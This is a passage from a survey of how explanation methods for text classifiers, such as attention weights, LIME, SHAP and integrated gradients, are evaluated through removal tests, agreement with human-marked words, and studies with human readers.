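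The results are still useful to someone who wants to know which words the label depends on. A removal test measures that dependence, and a method designed to find those words should do well on it. Madsen and colleagues likewise define a faithful attribution partly by whether its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, as long as the model has learned to handle such changed inputs. The results are weaker evidence about other questions, such as which words the model used to build its internal vectors.

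Explanation methods that alter the input don't always do best on tests that also alter it. When Atanasova and colleagues tested explanations by masking words, gradients did better than occlusion, LIME and the Shapley estimate. Basu and Chakraborty compared LIME with attention on BERT by keeping the top-ranked words and altering the rest. LIME's choice of words preserved more of the prediction on film-review sentences (0.62 against 0.40) and on sentence pairs (0.45 against 0.35), but less on IMDb (0.18 against 0.39). On two datasets of questions about longer passages, both methods preserved about a tenth of the prediction or less, with attention slightly ahead. LIME's scores probably become too noisy in long texts, as Yang and colleagues found for Kernel SHAP. DeYoung and colleagues, in contrast, found LIME ahead on every dataset, so its advantage over attention is less certain for long texts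 than for short ones.

Attention also does worse than some methods that don't remove words. Liu and colleagues compared it with gradient-based scores in classifiers with a single attention layer, on text tasks and some image tasks. Average comprehensiveness was 0.25 for attention, 0.36 for attention times gradient and 0.37 for integrated gradients. Random scores reached 0.06, so attention did contain useful information, but multiplying the weights by their gradients captured considerably more.

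## Studies with human readers and human-marked words

Removal tests measure how a classifier reacts to missing words, without human readers. Researchers have involved people in two ways. Some ask people to mark the words that justify a label, then count how many of those words an explanation also selects. This measures plausibility, because people mark their own reasons and not the classifier's. Others show people the explanations and measure whether they work faster, make fewer mistakes or predict the classifier's output more accurately.

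### Matching the words that people mark

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, compared attention, LIME and Anchors on pairs of sentences, such as "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and "The kids are frowning". An LSTM with attention between the two sentences decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had marked the words they considered essential to each label. If $P$ is the share of a method's selected words that people had marked, and $R$ is the share of marked words that the method selected, its score is

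$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Method | F1, first sentence | F1, second sentence | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Attention after training with penalties | 0.22 | 0.58 | not reported |
| Anchors | 0.27 | 0.58 | 10 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.62 | 64 |
| Selecting every word | 0.31 | 0.52 | none |

People marked 18.5% of the words in the first sentences and 35.2% in the second, and these percentages determine the scores in the last row, where every word is selected. Selecting every word gives a recall of 1 and scores higher than ordinary attention on both sentences. LIME is the only method in the table that clearly scores higher than selecting every word on the first sentence.

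These scores measure plausibility, but they also give some reason to doubt attention's faithfulness. LIME's scores come from changes in the classifier's output, so its agreement with the human marks suggests that this classifier depended on many of the marked words, most of which attention did not select.

Thorne and colleagues raised attention's score by changing how they trained the classifier. They added penalties that discourage evenly spread weights and push at least one weight in each sentence up and at least one down. The classifier never trained on human marks, although the researchers used marked examples to choose the settings. They also trained a network directly on the marks, and this network scored 0.56 and 0.65. It tended to select common words such as *man*, *woman* and *dog*, which people often mark in these sentences whatever the label. A network can evidently learn which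 words people usually mark without learning much about why a particular pair got its label.

People also disagree about which words matter. El Zini and colleagues had ten data scientists mark words in 1,973 sentences from film reviews, with more than one person marking each sentence. In 45% of the sentences where anyone marked a word, no word was marked by all of that sentence's annotators. Some marks look odd out of context, such as *grief* as evidence for a positive label in "the film tunes into a grief that could lead a man across centuries".

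For all eight sentiment classifiers in the study, Anchors matched the human marks better than LIME and SHAP did, but LIME did best on the study's own test of faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty similarly found almost no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human marks in three language models.

El Zini and colleagues also found that explanations of transformers matched the words people marked better than explanations of most other classifiers did, and they conclude that attention matches human reasoning. This doesn't follow, because none of the three explanation methods uses attention weights. Transformers may respond to more of the words that people consider relevant.

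Eye tracking records where people look as they read, without asking them for their reasons. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) recorded the gaze of 23 people as they read film plots and answered questions. For LSTMs and convolutional networks, attention closer to human gaze was associated with better answers. This was not true of the transformer XLNet, although it answered best. A model can evidently do a task well even when its attention is quite different from a human reader's.

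### ExpNet: learning to imitate human marks

If the goal is to match human marks, a network can learn to do so. In *Learning to Explain*, George Mihaila trained a small network called ExpNet to turn BERT's attention weights into a score for each token. Its input for token $j$ consists of two weights from each of the 12 heads in the last layer, the weight that CLS gives to the token and the weight that the token gives to CLS:

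$$\mathbf{f}_j=\big[A^{(1)}_{\text{CLS},j},\dots,A^{(12)}_{\text{CLS},j},\;A^{(1)}_{j,\text{CLS}},\dots,A^{(12)}_{j,\text{CLS}}\big]$$

A hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into a probability that a person would mark the token. ExpNet selects every token with a probability above 0.5, or the highest one if there are none, and leaves BERT unchanged.

Mihaila used three tasks: sentiment in film-review sentences, grammatical errors and hate speech. ExpNet learned from two tasks at a time and explained decisions on the third, so it could not memorise the vocabulary of the test task. Only the hate-speech data came with human marks for training. For the other two tasks, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts, using instructions that Mihaila tuned on small sets of human-marked examples. The table shows F1 scores for ExpNet and 7 of the 13 comparison methods, measured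 against the marks in the test sets.

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| Grad-CAM (gradient-based) | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
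| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet beats the best of the other methods by 14% on sentiment, 31% on grammar and 19% on hate speech. But the gain on grammar is mostly an effect of the scoring. The other methods had to select a fixed number of words, 15 for grammar, while ExpNet could select fewer. Most test sentences were apparently no longer than 15 words, because last-layer attention selected every marked word, but only 21% of the words it selected were marked. Selecting whole sentences gives an F1 of about 0.355, almost exactly what most of the other methods scored.

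On the sentiment task, ExpNet selected 2.3 times as many words as people had marked, and 28.5% of its selections matched theirs, compared with 39% for attention times gradient. Mihaila also compared complete rankings, which don't depend on how many words a method selects. ExpNet's ranking was the best on sentiment, but some gradient-based methods were slightly ahead on the other two tasks. ExpNet's advantage therefore comes partly from how it decides how many words to highlight.

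It is also unclear how much of the test marking people did. According to the main text, two people independently marked the sentiment and grammar test sets, but according to an appendix, they checked a subset of marks that a language model had produced.

Mihaila gives several reasons for aiming for plausibility. Removing tokens creates texts unlike the training data, a model may make up for a missing word by using others, and without a known correct explanation, tests of faithfulness risk being circular. He adds that in high-stakes uses, people above all need explanations they can understand. The first three are real problems with measuring faithfulness, but they don't make agreement with human-marked words a substitute for faithfulness. A doctor or judge who relies on a prediction needs an explanation that is both understandable and true of the model.

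Of three versions of ExpNet tested on hate speech, the one that best matched human marks used only attention weights that cannot affect the classifier's decision. These are the weights that other tokens give to CLS in BERT's last layer. This version reached an F1 of 0.503, compared with 0.484 for the version that used only the weights CLS gives to the tokens and 0.473 for the full network. The weights given to CLS may still correlate with something the classifier used earlier.

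Mihaila accepts that ExpNet's scores are "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" and not ground truth. ExpNet explains about 14 texts a second, compared with 19 for last-layer attention, 1 for SHAP and 0.12 for LIME. It is better suited to highlighting probable evidence for a reader than to revealing a classifier's faults.

### Whether highlights help people label texts

Bhan and colleagues tested whether highlighting helps readers by having 100 employees of a data science consulting firm label 100 texts each. The instructions emphasized speed or care, depending on the task. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, and the other two were to choose between two film genres. The researchers highlighted important words in shades of blue, using last-layer attention, LIME, SHAP or random scores, and changed the method from text to text. The table shows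 the average response time and the share of correct answers.

| Task | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| First genre task | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Second genre task | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

People answered faster with attention-based highlights than with random ones, by 6% in the sentiment task and 12% in the second genre task, and both differences were statistically significant. The 6% gain is striking because participants in the sentiment task did not know what the colours meant and had no reason to hurry. In the first genre task, no method made a significant difference, and people were slightly slower with attention than with random highlights. Overall, attention helped about as much as LIME and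 SHAP, and it needs far less computation.

Bhan and colleagues also say that attention significantly improved accuracy, but they report significance tests only for response times. The gains in accuracy over random highlights were 0.9, 1.0 and 2.9 percentage points. The experiment also had no plain-text condition, so the difference in response times may have arisen because random highlights slowed people down rather than because the other highlights sped them up.

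A bigger limitation for judging explanations is that Bhan and colleagues showed participants only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. A highlight on *waste* helps someone recognise a negative review whether or not the classifier used that word. Participants never had to notice that a highlighted word supported a wrong label, or that the classifier had relied on something irrelevant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attention can guide a reader through a text, but it provides almost no evidence about whether attention explains the classifier.

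### Whether people can predict the classifier

A more direct test is to ask people to predict the classifier's output. Researchers usually hide the explanation while people predict, since a highlight on *waste* could reveal that the answer is "negative". *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods, including LIME, on text and tabular data. People predicted the output for new inputs and for altered versions of inputs they had already seen. LIME improved both kinds of prediction on tabular data, but no method definitively improved both on text. People also gave high ratings to one kind of explanation that did not clearly improve their predictions, so users' ratings are a poor test of what they have learned from an explanation.

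*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) includes a similar experiment with attention. Thirty crowdworkers each saw 40 film reviews with a BERT classifier's decisions and some words highlighted, then guessed the classifier's output on 20 reviews without highlights. The classifier was wrong on half of the reviews, so workers could not do well just by judging the sentiment. They guessed correctly 69% of the time after seeing highlights based on attention, 68% after LIME highlights and 75% after random ones. With ten people per group, none of the differences was significant.

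In the same study, attention worked much better for teaching other models. A second BERT trained on 1,000 of the classifier's decisions predicted its output with 91.5% accuracy. When the training also included the words that attention ranked highest, accuracy rose to 93.9%; with LIME's words it was 91.3%. LIME was at a disadvantage because it had only two altered copies per token, far fewer than its usual 5,000. The classifier was also right 93.5% of the time, so any highlights that point to sentiment words would help a model learn to imitate it. When the researchers removed words from the reviews, LIME had a higher comprehensiveness score than attention, 0.32 against 0.28.

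People may need to experiment with a classifier before they can understand it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 participants edit hotel reviews and see how the classifier's output changed. The classifiers distinguished genuine reviews from fake ones. People do this correctly only about 60% of the time, so they have few firm expectations about it. Participants first guessed the classifier's label, then tried to change it by editing the review without altering the experience it described. They saw explanations for 20 practice reviews but not for 10 test reviews. The table gives the results for BERT in percent.

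| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Coefficients of a linear imitator | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a list of cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped them change labels while the highlights were visible, but not afterwards. Only the list of cue words clearly helped in the test. Arora and colleagues made this list by training a linear model to imitate BERT on 13,700 further reviews, then selecting the 20 words with the most influence on each label. People apparently learned more from a short list of words that generally influence the classifier than from explanations of individual decisions.

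The group that saw LIME trusted it even though it did not help them. For their first replacement, these participants chose one of the top 20% of highlighted words 67% of the time, the highest share in any group. Those edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitator. The experiment did not include attention, so it does not show whether attention would have done better.

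### Catching errors and false trust

Explanations that help people predict a classifier's output may not help them make better decisions. Lai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which highlighted words did little to help people detect deceptive reviews or media bias. People can also misread a faithful heatmap. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), word length affected how important people thought a word was, even though the colours showed its importance explicitly.

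Recent experiments provide little evidence about whether highlights help people catch errors. *IXAM* (2025) tested an interface that explains a model's prediction of which of several candidates wrote a text. Three participants worked on ten cases each, four of which the model got wrong. They rated the new explanations 4 or 5 for helpfulness and the older ones 1 or 2, but three people are too few to show whether the explanations exposed the model's mistakes.

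*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) used a simple classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most. Participants corrected its labels, and some also corrected its list of words. Giving feedback affected how accurate they thought the classifier was and how much they trusted it, but neither measure shows whether they noticed its errors.

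The danger is greatest when a classifier is right for the wrong reason. If the film-review classifier that relies on numerals came with a heatmap that highlighted *waste* and *dull*, the heatmap would help a reader who only wanted to find the criticism in a long review. But a developer deciding whether to use the classifier would see correct labels with sensible reasons and approve it, and it would then fail on reviews from a website where numerals are as common in praise as in criticism. An experiment could detect this by giving people a classifier with a planted shortcut, including decisions where the shortcut leads to the right label, and counting how many people discover the shortcut with each kind of explanation.
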